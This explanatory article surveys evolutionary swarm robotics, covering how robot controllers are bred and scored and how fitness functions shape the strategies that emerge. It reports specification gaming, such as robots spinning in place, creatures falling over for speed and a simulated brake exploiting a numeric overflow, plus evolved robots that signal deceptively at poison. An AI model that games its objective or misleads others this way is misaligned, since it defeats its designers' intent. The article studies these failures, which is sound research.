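# Unexpected collective strategies in evolved robot swarms and what they show about objectives

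## How robot groups are evolved and what counts as an unexpected strategy

Evolutionary swarm robotics programs groups of robots by artificial selection. Engineers generate many random control programs, score how a group of robots behaves under each one (usually in simulation), breed new programs from those with the best scores, and repeat the cycle many times. Researchers have used the method to make robots gather in one place, move together, forage and carry heavy objects. Some groups have behaved in ways their designers did not foresee. A few of these behaviours were better than anything the designers had in mind, while others earned high scores without doing the job. The score is a written statement of the task, so each unforeseen strategy is also evidence of how much of the task that statement captured.

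### Why designers turn to evolution

*Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) defines a robot swarm as a decentralised system of identical robots, each acting only on information available to it locally. A designer may want the group to gather, spread out or carry items, but has to achieve this through a program that runs on each robot. The group's behaviour then depends on many interactions between robots, which are hard to predict.

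Dorigo, Trianni and colleagues, in *Evolving Self-Organizing Behaviors for a Swarm-bot*, describe two steps for working backwards from the group to the robot. The designer must first describe the group's behaviour as the result of interactions among individual behaviours, and then turn those individual behaviours into a program. Both steps are difficult because a robot's behaviour depends on both its program and its surroundings, and much of its surroundings consists of other robots. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, state that there is no general method for deriving individual rules from a desired group behaviour. Designers borrow from social insects or proceed by trial and error. Borrowing is limited because an ant's body and its ways of affecting other ants differ from a robot's, and some artificial systems have no counterpart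 in nature.

The gap has not closed since. In *Designing robot swarms*, Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) call the search for rules that produce one particular collective behaviour a "puzzle", which designers can solve with enough time and expertise. They call finding a single approach that would solve many such puzzles a harder "problem". They describe work on this problem as a shift from devising rules to optimisation, in which the designer specifies the task and a search procedure looks for programs that perform it.

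Artificial evolution is one such procedure. It avoids the backward step because it scores the group as a whole and never needs an account of what any single robot contributes. Gomes and colleagues describe it as automatic trial and error, judged at the level of the swarm. This also leaves room for surprise, because nobody decides what each robot should do, and so nobody has a detailed expectation of the result before the group starts acting.

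The evolved program is most often a small neural network, in which case the technique is called neuroevolution. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) treats neuroevolution as the traditional approach and contrasts it with a newer, modular one, in which an algorithm selects and tunes ready-made software modules. Another alternative is reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to adjust a program during training. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) still counts neuroevolution among the earliest and most studied techniques in the field.

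### One evolutionary run, step by step

Dorigo and colleagues wanted small wheeled robots, called s-bots, to find one another and gather in a walled arena three metres square. Each simulated robot had eight proximity sensors, three directional microphones and a speaker that emitted a constant tone, which other robots could hear from up to 75 centimetres away. They made the arena larger than that range so that no robot could sense everything at once.

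The first step is to encode a controller, the program that turns one robot's sensor readings into its actions. Here the controller was about the simplest neural network possible, with twelve inputs (the eleven sensors and one constant) connected directly to two outputs, which set the speeds of the left and right wheels. Each of the 24 connections had a weight between −10 and +10, encoded in eight binary digits, so a string of 192 digits described a complete controller. The run began with 100 random strings.

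The simulator decoded each string into a network and placed an identical copy in every robot of a group. The robots started from random positions and ran for 90 simulated seconds. Every string went through eight trials, with a group size of four to eight robots drawn anew for each trial. Dorigo and colleagues varied the size because a controller evolved only in groups of one size might rely on that number and fail in larger groups.

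Then came the score. The fitness function, the formula that scores a controller by how its robots behaved, was in each trial

F = (1/W) · Σ D(t) · S(t),

where the sum runs over the last W time steps of the trial. D(t) measures how closely the robots have gathered around the group's centre at time t, and S(t) measures how far they are moving in straight lines. Scoring only the end of the trial gave the robots time to search for each other first. The window W was 800 divided by the number of robots, which comes to 20 seconds for a group of four and 10 for a group of eight, so that larger groups did not lose points for taking longer to assemble. A string's fitness was its average over the eight trials.

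Selection picked the 20 best strings, and each produced five offspring. Mutation gave every digit in an offspring a 3 per cent chance of flipping, which changed about six of the 192 digits on average. The 100 offspring then replaced their parents entirely. An evolutionary run consisted of 100 such generations from a random start, and a second run with the same settings can produce a different result.

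Even a run of this modest size takes 80,000 trials, or 2,000 hours of robot time, so nearly all of this work happens in simulation. To keep the computation manageable, Dorigo and colleagues evolved their controllers in a simplified model of the robot, then tested the results in a far more detailed one.

When Dorigo and colleagues scored gathering alone, the runs often converged on robots that came together and then turned on the spot. They added S(t) to prevent this. Because the two terms multiply, a tight cluster of spinning robots now scored poorly. The first formula was a sensible measure of gathering, and its omission became clear only from the robots' behavior.

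### Shared controllers and shared scores

Dorigo and colleagues used homogeneous groups, in which all the robots carry identical copies of one controller, and gave each group a single score. Groups can also be heterogeneous, with robots that carry different controllers. In either kind of group, selection can favour the best teams or the best individual robots. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) compared all four combinations in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*.

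To build a homogeneous team, their algorithm took two parents, combined and mutated their strings into one new string, and copied it into all ten robots. The parents were either two high-scoring teams or two high-scoring robots. To build a heterogeneous team, the algorithm repeated the process ten times, making a new string for each robot. If selection favoured teams, it picked two high-scoring teams and then a random member of each. This weakened the link between a controller's quality and its chance of reproducing, because a poor controller can belong to a high-scoring team.

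The robots, two centimetres wide, searched a 50-centimetre arena for tokens and pushed them to a white wall. One robot could move a small token, but a large token needed at least two. Waibel and colleagues ran three tasks (small tokens only, large tokens only, and a mixture) with 20 independent runs of 300 generations for every combination.

In the task with only small tokens, heterogeneous teams under individual selection did best. Their lead disappeared once the experimenters equalised how many different controllers each method tried and how often it tested each one. In the task with only large tokens, homogeneous teams scored up to 70 per cent higher than heterogeneous ones. Selecting teams rather than individual robots made no measurable difference for homogeneous teams in any task, because all the members of a team carried the same string and any of them would pass it on.

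In the mixed task, the most instructive one, a small token gave one point to the robot that delivered it. A large token gave one point to each of the ten team members, regardless of who pushed it, so it was worth ten points to the team. Heterogeneous teams under individual selection nevertheless collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones, while the other three combinations collected a higher proportion of the large ones. According to Waibel and colleagues, this is likely because a robot that helped with a large token raised its team mates' scores as much as its own, so a team mate that spent the same time on small tokens scored higher. The arena and the point values were the same in all four combinations, so the groups' strategies differed because of which robots carried which controllers and whose points counted in selection.

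Most researchers choose homogeneous teams with team selection. They say, among other reasons, that such teams need fewer evaluations, scale up more easily and cope better with the loss of a robot. Waibel and colleagues note that robots with the same genes can still come to behave differently, for example because they start from different conditions. A robot beside a wall receives different sensor readings from a robot beside another robot, so the same network produces different actions.

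### The intended task, the fitness function and specification gaming

The intended task is what the designers want the group to do, and the fitness function determines what selection rewards. Kraus and Kuckling observe that users of automatic design generally assume the controller with the highest score will also perform the task satisfactorily. They doubt that this is easy to arrange. A measure of the final outcome alone may give the search too little information in its early stages, when every group fails about equally. A measure that also prescribes how the robots should do the task is, in their view, prone to "reward hacking", where robots score highly without behaving as desired. The s-bots are a slight complication, because the plain outcome measure let them settle into spinning, and adding a term about how they moved fixed the problem.

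*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It uses "task specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward. For evolved robots, the task specification is everything that guides the search, including the fitness function, the simulator, the robots' bodies, their starting positions and the length of a trial. In the s-bot trials, it also includes the varying group sizes.

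*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known example involving single creatures. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for average speed over the ground and got tall, rigid bodies that gained their speed by falling over. He prevented this by letting each creature topple and settle before measuring its speed.

Sims's case is clear because falling is obviously not walking. Many other cases are less clear. Krakovna and colleagues concede that no objective test separates gaming the objective from welcome ingenuity, and the distinction is even harder to draw when a whole group produces the behaviour.

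### Surprise, and a collection of surprises

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from the experimenter's expectations, whether those come from intuition, past experience or theory. Their definition does not mention the task. "Emergence" is the usual word for group behaviour that nobody programmed directly. Vega and Nowzari (2025) similarly argue in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that whether an observer sees emergence depends on what that observer perceives and already knows. They add that the label may change as understanding grows.

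Surprise and gaming therefore do not always occur together. Robots that turn on the spot may have surprised the first person to see them and would surprise nobody who had read about the s-bots, but they would fall short of the intended task in either case. A group may also astonish its designers by doing exactly what they wanted. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate in hindsight how predictable an event was, so readers of these stories tend to think they would have seen the result coming.

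Their collection is the best-known record of such events in digital evolution, the wider field that breeds programs, virtual creatures and robot controllers inside computers. They sort the stories into four rough kinds:

- Misspecified fitness functions, where the score diverges from what the experimenter meant. Sims's falling creatures belong here.
- Exposed bugs, where a high score depends on a fault in the software or hardware. In one case a simulated brake for landing aircraft earned perfect marks by producing a force too large for the computer to store, which the program then read as zero.
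- Valid solutions beyond expectation. A six-legged robot, scored for walking without its feet touching the ground, turned over and walked on its elbows.
- Convergence with biology, such as self-copying programs that became parasites and used their neighbours' code to reproduce.

Only the first two kinds involve a fault in the specification. The third is a success by the experimenter's own standards, and the fourth is a resemblance that can occur with either success or failure. An unexpected strategy alone is therefore not evidence that the designers wrote a poor fitness function.

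Only one story in the collection is about how robots in a group treat one another. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small two-wheeled robots that earned points for finding food and avoiding poison. Red lights marked both, and the robots could tell food from poison only at close range. Each robot also carried a blue light. Under conditions that the experimenters expected to favour altruism, the robots evolved to light up at the food, which showed others where it was. In some experiments, once robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up at the poison. When selection made the robots compete, Mitri and colleagues expected them to stop signalling altogether, but some kept lighting up at the food and drove behind it, where the others could not see the light. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution, which seems right because the competing robots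 were doing what their own scores rewarded. The case is less informative about groups that share one score, because no member of such a group gains by misleading another.

The way these anecdotes were collected limits what anyone can conclude from them. The organisers sent a call to mailing lists in the field, received more than 90 submissions and published a "greatest hits" selection, with 27 stories in the March 2018 version and 32 in a later one. They wanted to collect these results because most are never published, and they give three reasons for this. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The surprising result was often irrelevant to the research question or an obstacle to it. Researchers also tend, by convention, to report the final, successful experiments as if they had run no others.

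The collection does establish that unexpected strategies occur and that many researchers have encountered them. The first version alone drew on the work of more than 50 researchers, who used different simulators, bodies and tasks, so the stories cannot all come from quirks in one laboratory's software.

The collection does not show how often surprises occur, because the organisers asked only for experiments with unexpected results and nobody counted the rest. Publication habits tend to make the ordinary literature understate surprise, and the call for good stories tends to make the collection overstate it. The size of neither bias is known, so one cannot be used to correct the other. The number of examples of each of the four kinds does not show how common that kind is either, because the organisers chose examples for interest. Lehman and colleagues write that the most common source of surprise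 is probably a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they did select. This is the judgement of experienced practitioners and deserves some respect, but it is not based on a count. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to get one.

One group story out of 32 does not show that groups surprise their designers less often than single robots do, because the collection does not include the number of group experiments its contributors had run. Studies that report every run are better evidence because readers can calculate how often surprises occur. Waibel and colleagues' finding about the neglected large tokens rests on 20 independent runs for each combination, which is enough to rule out a fluke, though only for that arena and scoring method.

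## Three identical robots that took up different roles

*Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots* (Quinn, Smith and colleagues, 2003) reports on all ten evolutionary runs and examines the best resulting team closely. Its three robots were identical, each controlled by a small neural network, yet each did a different job. As far as the experimenters knew, this was the first published case of artificial evolution designing cooperative behaviour for real robots.

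### The robots and their task

Each robot was a box about 17 centimetres square and 11 centimetres high, with a driven wheel on either side and a top speed of about 6 centimetres per second. Its controller received readings from four infrared sensors, two at the front and two at the back. Each sensor emitted a beam of infrared light and measured how much nearby objects reflected back. The robots also carried a camera, a compass and bump sensors, but Quinn and colleagues gave the controllers no access to them. The robots could not send each other radio messages.

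This left each robot with very little information. It could detect another robot's body only within about 18 centimetres. Each reading was a single number that depended on the distance to the object, the angle of its surface and how much of the beam struck it, so a weak reading could come from a distant robot or from a nearby one at an angle. Earlier designers of coordinated robot groups had mostly avoided this difficulty by letting their robots share information by radio, such as their positions or roles.

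Every trial began with the three robots on an open floor, facing in random directions, with a gap of 10 to 22 centimetres between each robot and its nearest neighbour. The group then had three simulated minutes to move its centre 1 metre from where it started, without any robot colliding or losing touch with the others.

### What the fitness function rewarded

The score for one trial was

F = P · Σ G(t) · (1 − tanh(s(t)/20)),

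where the sum runs over the time steps of the trial, five to the second.

The gain in distance, G(t), is the number of centimetres by which the centre of the group at time t exceeds its previous greatest distance from the start. A step that sets no new record earns nothing, so the robots cannot collect points by moving back and forth. Gains beyond 1 metre do not count.

The bracket is the penalty for dispersal. While every robot is within sensor range of at least one other, s(t) is zero and the group receives the full reward for its movement. When a robot strays, s(t) is its distance beyond sensor range in centimetres. A robot 10 centimetres out of range cuts the reward for that step to about 54 per cent, and at 20 centimetres the reward falls to 24 per cent. It never falls quite to zero, so an early team that scatters still gets some reward for moving, and selection can favour the scattered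 teams that do better.

P is the collision penalty, equal to 1 − c/40 for c collisions. The simulator stopped a trial at 20 collisions, by which point the team had lost half its score.

A team that never scatters or collides scores the sum of its gains, so the full metre is worth 100 points. Because the parts of the score are multiplied, three robots that huddle together without moving score nothing. Arranz, Noble and Silverman, in *The origins of communication revisited*, gave pairs of simulated robots a similar task but averaged a score for staying close with a score for travelling, so a pair could easily earn half marks by standing still.

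The formula used by Quinn and colleagues has no term for the group's shape, any one robot's contribution, or the direction a robot faces as it moves. A triangle or a side-by-side row of robots would have earned the same 100 points for covering the metre intact. Speed matters only because of the three-minute limit.

### A line with its leader in reverse

The best team travels in a line. The middle and rear robots drive forwards and the lead robot drives backwards, so the front two face each other throughout. Each robot swings from side to side, and Quinn and colleagues describe the team's movement in speeded-up film as almost snake-like. The front two respond closely to each other's swings, while the rear robot follows more loosely and at a different rhythm.

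The line moves at just over 1 centimetre per second, about a sixth of a single robot's top speed. It covers the metre in about a minute and a half, well within the time limit, and a faster team would have scored no higher for the same distance.

To find out whether each robot was contributing something different, the experimenters disturbed the line in several ways:

- They took away the rear robot. The other two stayed face to face, still swinging, but made no further progress. When the experimenters put the robot back, the line moved off again.
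- They took away the front robot. The middle robot swung round towards the rear one, and the two locked face to face and stayed where they were.
- They picked up the middle robot and turned it through 180 degrees. The line set off in the opposite direction, with the former rear robot now leading in reverse and the former leader at the back.
- They moved the rear robot to a position behind the front one. Again the line set off the other way, and each robot took the role that went with its new position.

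The line cannot travel without the rear robot, even though that robot appears only to follow. The middle robot drives forwards only while its back sensors detect a robot behind it, and the front robot backs away as the middle one advances.

Turning the middle robot round is the most informative test. If each robot had stored its role in a lasting internal state, the former leader would have continued to behave as the leader. Instead, the robots switched roles, so a robot's place in the line and the readings it receives there must keep it in its role. According to Quinn and colleagues, the networks do use short-term memory of recent inputs, but not to maintain roles.

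### How the roles are settled

Although the robots had identical controllers, the hand-built machines differed slightly in speed and sensor placement. In *Evolving Formation Movement for a Homogeneous Multi-Robot System* (2002), an earlier and longer report on the same experiment, Quinn, Smith and colleagues say they were concerned that evolution might exploit one particular set of differences, which would have made the group heterogeneous in effect. They therefore gave the simulated robots new random differences in every trial and tested every combination of three of their four real robots.

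This left the robots' positions and what they sensed there as the only possible differences between them. In simplified form, the evolved controller makes a robot drive in a small clockwise circle when it senses nothing, turn towards something it senses in front, and turn clockwise more tightly when it senses something only behind it.

From a random start, each robot circles until it senses another. What happens next depends on which part of the other robot it has found:

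- The side of a robot has no sensors, so a robot approached from the side does not react.
- A robot approached from behind senses the newcomer with its back sensors and turns sideways on.
- A robot approached from the front senses the newcomer with its front sensors and turns towards it. The two then lock face to face and swing in the pattern seen at the head of the line.

A locked pair goes nowhere until the third robot joins it. Quinn and colleagues call this a holding pattern, and it suits the task well because a pair that set off at once would often leave the third robot behind. The third robot keeps circling until it senses the beams from the back of one of the pair, then moves in behind that robot. The robot it joins becomes the middle of the line, the partner becomes the leader, and the group moves off.

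The process is not always so orderly. In one illustrated trial, robots B and C began to pair, but robot A circled round and interrupted them, and A and B ended up face to face. C then came up behind B, which made A the leader. Small differences in the robots' positions and orientations determined which role each one took.

Other groups of identical robots have also divided up roles. Baldassarre, Nolfi and Parisi, in *Evolving mobile robots able to display collective behaviour*, saw this in simulated robots that moved together towards a light. Ampatzis, Tuci and colleagues (2009) evolved a single controller for two real robots that had to physically join together. Nouyan, Groß and colleagues, in *Teamwork in Self-Organized Robot Colonies*, worked with up to 12 real robots and concluded that individuals don't need to differ for teamwork to occur.

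### Coordination through interference

The robots in the line keep track of each other almost entirely by sensing each other's infrared beams directly. Each proximity sensor is designed to measure its own reflected light, and light from another robot's emitter corrupts the measurement. A robot cannot tell direct light from reflected light, and a single reading may mix them. But a direct beam is detectable at about 30 centimetres, almost twice the range of a reflection, and it comes only from the front or back of a robot.

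Engineers usually try to get rid of such interference. Kornienko and Kornienko (2011), in *IR-based Communication and Perception in Microrobotic Swarms*, found that robots with four wide infrared channels disturbed one another when neighbours transmitted at the same time, so they changed to six narrower channels to prevent this at short range. Pugh, Raemy and colleagues (2009), in *A Fast On-Board Relative Positioning Module for Multi-Robot Systems*, wanted robots to travel in formation, as the Sussex team did, but considered plain infrared proximity sensing too prone to interference from obstacles and other robots for general use. Their module emits a coded infrared signal, and each robot checks that no other is transmitting before it sends. Robots with this module can work out the distance and direction of their neighbours and hold a precise formation the designer has chosen, which the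 evolved team cannot do, but the module shortened battery life by roughly 40 per cent.

Quinn and colleagues quote Maja Matarić, an experienced designer of robot groups. She wrote in 1995 that robots with only infrared sensors cannot tell whether another robot is heading towards them or away, and so cannot choose which one to follow. The evolved robots have the same limitation, but they never need to choose. A robot turns towards whatever its front sensors detect, and the other robot's reaction determines whether the two end up face to face or one behind the other.

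Evolution could use the beams only because the simulator included them. The experimenters had measured how strongly one robot's emitter registered on another's receiver, at distances up to 35 centimetres, and had built these readings into the simulator because real robots would have to cope with the interference. The simulator is part of the task specification, and here the evolved solution relied on an effect that had been accurately modelled as a nuisance.

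### How reliable the result was

Quinn and colleagues stopped four of the ten evolutionary runs early because they looked unpromising. The other six continued for 3,000 to 5,000 generations, and each produced a score above 95 out of 100. Those scores overstated how good the controllers were, because conditions were randomised in every generation and the highest scores came when they happened to be favourable. The experimenters therefore tested the best controller from each run in 5,000 new simulated trials.

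| Best controller of each run | Mean score in simulation | Standard deviation | Performance on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.71 | 3.6 | 100 successes in 100 trials |
| 2 | 99.22 | 6.4 | No apparent loss |
| 3 | 98.50 | 6.6 | No apparent loss |
| 4 | 95.04 | 11.7 | Noticeably worse |
| 5 | 93.01 | 18.7 | Noticeably worse |
| 6 | 89.78 | 24.8 | Noticeably worse |

The median score was 100 for all six, so even the weakest controller usually completed the task, and a minority of bad failures pulled its average down. Only the best controller was tested systematically on real robots. Its hundred successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, though a team that failed 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of matching them. The random variation in the simulator probably helped, because to score well a controller had to work with many slightly different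 versions of the robots.

The six teams behaved in significantly different ways, and the detailed description covers only the best team. The experiment therefore shows that this division of roles can evolve under this fitness function, but not how often it does.

### Turning at walls

The fitness function rewarded nothing beyond the first metre, but the line holds together indefinitely in simulation. Quinn and colleagues saw a line of real robots travel up to 10 metres, stopping only at obstacles. When the robots reached a wall, they stopped close to it without crashing and stayed in formation.

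To see whether evolution could overcome this, the experimenters started a new run from the successful controller. They put the robots in a simulated walled arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, doubled the trial to six minutes and rewarded the distance the team covered within the arena. After about 700 generations, the evolved team coped with walls reasonably well.

It does so by swapping roles. The leader, driving backwards, senses the wall with its back sensors, and the line halts. The wall also disturbs the leader's responses to the middle robot, and after a while the middle robot swings out of the leader's beams and turns to face the robot at the rear. The line then moves away from the wall, with the former rear robot leading in reverse. Neither the old fitness function nor the new one specified roles.

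The manoeuvre is slow because the middle robot rarely breaks free in under 20 seconds and sometimes needs a full minute. The delay reduces the distance the team covers and therefore its score. Quinn and colleagues suspect a trade-off, because a front pair that separated more easily at a wall would also separate more easily on open floor. Swapping roles has an advantage over leading the whole line through a U-turn, because the controllers cannot easily distinguish a wall from a robot. In a U-turn, each robot would sense the wall in turn with its front and back sensors, whereas when the line reverses, only the leader senses the wall, and only with its back sensors.

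### What the designers foresaw

Quinn and colleagues expected the robots to first arrange themselves into a formation and then move while keeping it. They also wrote that it "seems inevitable" that the robots would need different roles, such as a leader and two followers. But they did not know which roles would appear or how identical robots would divide them up. Because it was "unclear how the task would be solved", they let evolution determine even the size and wiring of the neural network.

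The researchers had seen a leader reverse before. *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (Quinn, 2001) describes a simulated version of the task with two robots. Of 30 runs, 27 succeeded, always with a leader and a follower, and the leader drove backwards in the run that Quinn analysed.

The early generations of that run show how such an arrangement can develop without a plan. At first the robots drove straight ahead. Then they evolved to avoid collisions, and pairs that met head-on became stuck, edging back and forth. By generation 110 some robots had begun to back away after a long standstill, and their partners, no longer blocked, drove forward after them. Backing away helped only because the partner still tended to drive straight ahead.

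At that stage leaders and followers carried different controllers. Shibuya and co-authors later asked whether the roles in these pairs came from such differences rather than from the robots' interaction, but Quinn reports that every successful run ended with robots that could take either role. The team of three had identical controllers from the start, so different controllers could not explain its roles. Arranz and colleagues replaced both the sensors and the type of controller and found a similar strategy, with one robot backing away and the other following, so the reversing leader is unlikely to be a quirk of one laboratory's software. Arranz and colleagues were less sure that the movements the pair uses to settle its roles count as communication, and called them "at best a borderline case of true signalling".

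Adding a third robot changed how the team started moving, in a way that the earlier work did not predict. Quinn's two robots set off as soon as they had settled who would lead. In the team of three, a pair stayed put until the third robot arrived behind it, and then the line started moving. No designer chose that arrangement, and the fitness function did not specify it. It was not a surprise in Lehman and colleagues' strict sense, however, because the experimenters had no definite expectation about the mechanism that the result could contradict.

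The team nevertheless did what its designers wanted, which was to travel, stay together and avoid collisions. The fitness function measured those three things, and the real robots achieved all of them in every trial, continuing well past the metre that earned points. The line moves slowly, but the designers had asked only for a metre in three minutes. Because this unforeseen strategy accomplished the intended task, it was not specification gaming.

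## Four robots that approached a light in three different ways

Baldassarre and colleagues published a similar experiment in the same year, with four simulated robots that had to stay together while travelling towards a light. Their fitness function added the rewards for staying together and for approaching the light instead of multiplying them, so a group could get a fair score while neglecting one behaviour. The evolved groups approached the light in one of three ways, depending partly on how the experimenters weighted the two rewards and partly on chance.

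### A sum of two rewards

All four robots carried the same controller. The group's score was

F = W · C + (1 − W) · S,

where C measures how compact the group is and S measures its speed towards the light. W is a number between 0 and 1 that the experimenters fix before a run. A formula of this kind is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds up the results.

A motionless group receives 0.5 for speed, because scores below 0.5 are for groups that move away from the light. A motionless group with the top score for tight packing would therefore score 0.75 overall with W at 0.5, and 0.9 with W at 0.8. Under the product that Quinn and colleagues used to score their three robots, a motionless group scored zero.

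### Flock, amoeba and rose

Baldassarre and colleagues named the three strategies flock, amoeba and rose. A flock heads straight for the light and moves fast. An amoeba also advances as a group, but its members keep changing places. A rose is a tight cluster that rotates as it slowly approaches the light.

The flock is the hardest of these to hold together. A robot at the rear gets closer to both the light and its companions by driving forwards. A robot at the front has its companions behind it, so it stretches the group if it speeds up and stops advancing if it turns back.

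Robots at the front and rear therefore have to react differently to their neighbours. The rear robots must head for their neighbours to keep up, but if the front robots did the same, they would turn round and the flock would stall. If the rear robots ignored their neighbours and drove at the light, any that had drifted to one side would stay there. One controller can produce both reactions, as in the three-robot team, because robots in the two positions sense different things. Baldassarre and colleagues describe robots that serve different functions in the group depending on circumstances.

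A rose probably needs less of this. Its robots circle close together, so none has to stay in front while the others follow.

### How the outcome changed with the weight

The experimenters carried out ten evolutionary runs at each of three weights.

| Weight on compactness (W) | Flocks | Amoebas | Roses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Two of the nine roses at 0.8 were a variant of the basic pattern.

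They also tried the two extremes as controls. At W = 1, where only compactness counted, the robots formed a motionless cluster. At W = 0, where only speed counted, they travelled without forming a group. Rewarding one behaviour did not produce the other, so the fitness function needed both terms.

Other features of group motion do appear without being rewarded. In *EvoFlock*, Reynolds (2026) evolved settings for a hand-written model of flocking birds and scored the simulated birds on their distance from the nearest neighbour, their speed and how well they avoided obstacles. The birds also flew on nearly parallel paths, though the score did not reward this. Before the experiments, it was unclear whether parallel flight would need its own term in the score. Designers may have to run the search to find out which parts of a task they can leave out of the score.

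Ten runs per weight is a small sample. The increase from no roses at 0.5 to six at 0.75 is probably real, because a gap that large would arise only about 1 per cent of the time if the weight made no difference (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts). The further increase from six roses to nine could easily be chance, since a gap of that size would arise about 30 per cent of the time even if the weight made no difference. Chance also affected runs with the same fitness function and settings, as six of the runs at 0.5 ended in flocks and four in amoebas.

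### What a weight means

W sets an exchange rate between compactness and speed, which is more exact than saying that 0.75 makes compactness three times as important. At 0.5, a gain of 0.01 in compactness makes up for a loss of 0.01 in speed. At 0.75 it makes up for a loss of 0.03, and at 0.8 for a loss of 0.04. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) calls the weighted sum "fully compensatory" because a good enough result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another.

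An invented example shows how this affects the choice between standing still and travelling. A still cluster has a compactness of 0.9 and, like any motionless group, a speed score of 0.5. A flock is slightly looser, with a compactness of 0.8, but has a speed score of 0.9.

| W | Still cluster | Flock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

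The flock scores 0.1 lower on compactness and 0.4 higher on speed, so the two behaviours tie at W = 0.8, where compactness has four times the weight of speed. Weights of 0.75 and 0.9 therefore define different tasks, even though a designer might use either to mean "mostly compactness". The best behaviour is to travel at 0.75 and to stand still at 0.9.

Frommann warns that weights in general depend on how the designer scales each term, and so does this tie. Suppose the speed scale started at 0 for a motionless group and still reached 1 at full speed. The still cluster's speed score would fall from 0.5 to 0 and the flock's from 0.9 to 0.8, and the tie would move from W = 0.8 to about 0.89. The original scale favours standing still because its scores range only from 0.5 to 1. Two designers could therefore agree on a weight of 0.85 without noticing that the still cluster scores higher on one's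 scale and the flock on the other's.

Weighted sums can also miss useful compromises. Suppose the invented example also includes a rose with a speed score of 0.6. At W = 0.8, the rose scores 0.824 and beats both the still cluster and the flock if its compactness is 0.88, but if its compactness is 0.86, it scores 0.808 and loses, as it does at every other weight. A designer might still reasonably want this second rose, because neither the still cluster nor the flock is better than it on both measures. Frommann tested 99 weights on a set of compromises with this property, and the weighted sum selected only the two extremes. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that weighted sums also struggled to find such compromises in reinforcement learning with several objectives.

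It is unclear how much this matters for robots. In *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015) call the usual weighted sum "somewhat arbitrary" but doubt that the compromises it cannot reach are a serious problem in practice. They think the available compromises in evolutionary robotics often have a shape that a weighted sum can handle, and that designers mostly want a varied set of good solutions, not every possible one.

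### A wrong objective, or a search that fell short

When evolved robots stand still or barely advance, the designer may have chosen the wrong objective, or the search may have missed a better solution. In the invented example, a still cluster scores higher than the flock when W is above 0.8. The objective is then wrong, and a more powerful search would find the still cluster more reliably. When W is below 0.8, the flock scores higher, so a run that ends in a still cluster has missed a better solution.

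The search did fall short at W = 0.75, where the flock scored best of the strategies but appeared in only one run out of ten. Baldassarre and colleagues think the flock was harder to evolve because it is more complex. This is plausible because its front and rear robots face opposing demands, and a controller that handles only one of the two positions gains little.

The single flock proves that a better-scoring solution was available and that the other nine runs missed it, though one example is little evidence of how often flocks evolve. None of the runs at 0.8 produced a flock, and the number of roses alone is not enough to determine whether a rose was the best solution at that weight or just the easiest to find.

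A designer can tell the two failures apart by using the fitness function to score a controller that behaves as intended, then comparing that score with the score of the controller the search found. The formula is at fault if the intended behaviour scores lower, and the search is at fault if it scores higher. Scoring the flock from 0.75 at 0.8 could have settled the matter. Designers usually turn to evolution because they have no such controller, but before starting a run they can still estimate how the intended behaviour and the laziest alternative would score, as in the table of invented numbers.

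When the search falls short, a designer can repeat the run and keep the highest-scoring result. If flocks really evolve in one run out of ten, ten runs have about a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one, and thirty runs about 96 per cent. Repeating the run this way makes things worse when the objective is wrong, because the wrong behaviour scores highest.

*Beyond black-box optimization* (Doncieux and Mouret, 2014), a review of how evolutionary robotics guides its searches, makes the same distinction between methods. It calls a method a "goal refiner" if it changes what counts as a good solution, and a "process helper" if it helps the search. According to Doncieux's lecture slides *evo to devo* (2014), the test is whether the method changes the optimum of the fitness function. The term that Dorigo and colleagues added to stop their s-bots from spinning was a goal refiner, because tight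 clusters of spinning robots had been scoring well.

Changing a weight can refine the goal or only help the search. In the invented example, lowering W from 0.9 to 0.75 refines the goal, because the flock replaces the still cluster as the best solution. Lowering W again to 0.5 keeps the flock as the best solution and widens its lead from 0.025 to 0.15, which only helps the search. Something similar may explain why Baldassarre and colleagues got six flocks at 0.5 and one at 0.75.

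### Both failures in later experiments

Trianni and López-Ibáñez provide a case of each failure, with 20 runs for every set of conditions. In the case of the wrong objective, they wanted a single robot to travel all the way round a looping maze. They used a well-known fitness function that rewards driving fast and straight while keeping away from walls, but doesn't reward completing the circuit. The search worked, and the evolved robots did what the function rewarded very well. At every corner they spun quickly on the spot, always in the same direction, so they didn't have to work out which way the maze turned. As a result they got trapped and covered less than 20 per cent of the maze. Robots that followed a wall explored far more of it, but evolution under this function never produced them because they gave up speed to keep a constant distance from the wall.

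In their flocking experiment, the evolutionary search sometimes failed to find high-scoring behaviour. Ten simulated robots had to travel as a group, with no light to guide them. The score was a weighted sum of motion, meaning how far the centre of the group moved during a trial, and cohesion, meaning how close the robots were to that centre at the end. With 0.8 of the weight on motion, a motionless cluster earned nothing for motion and could score at most 0.2, much less than a moderately good flock. Some runs at that weight still ended in motionless clusters.

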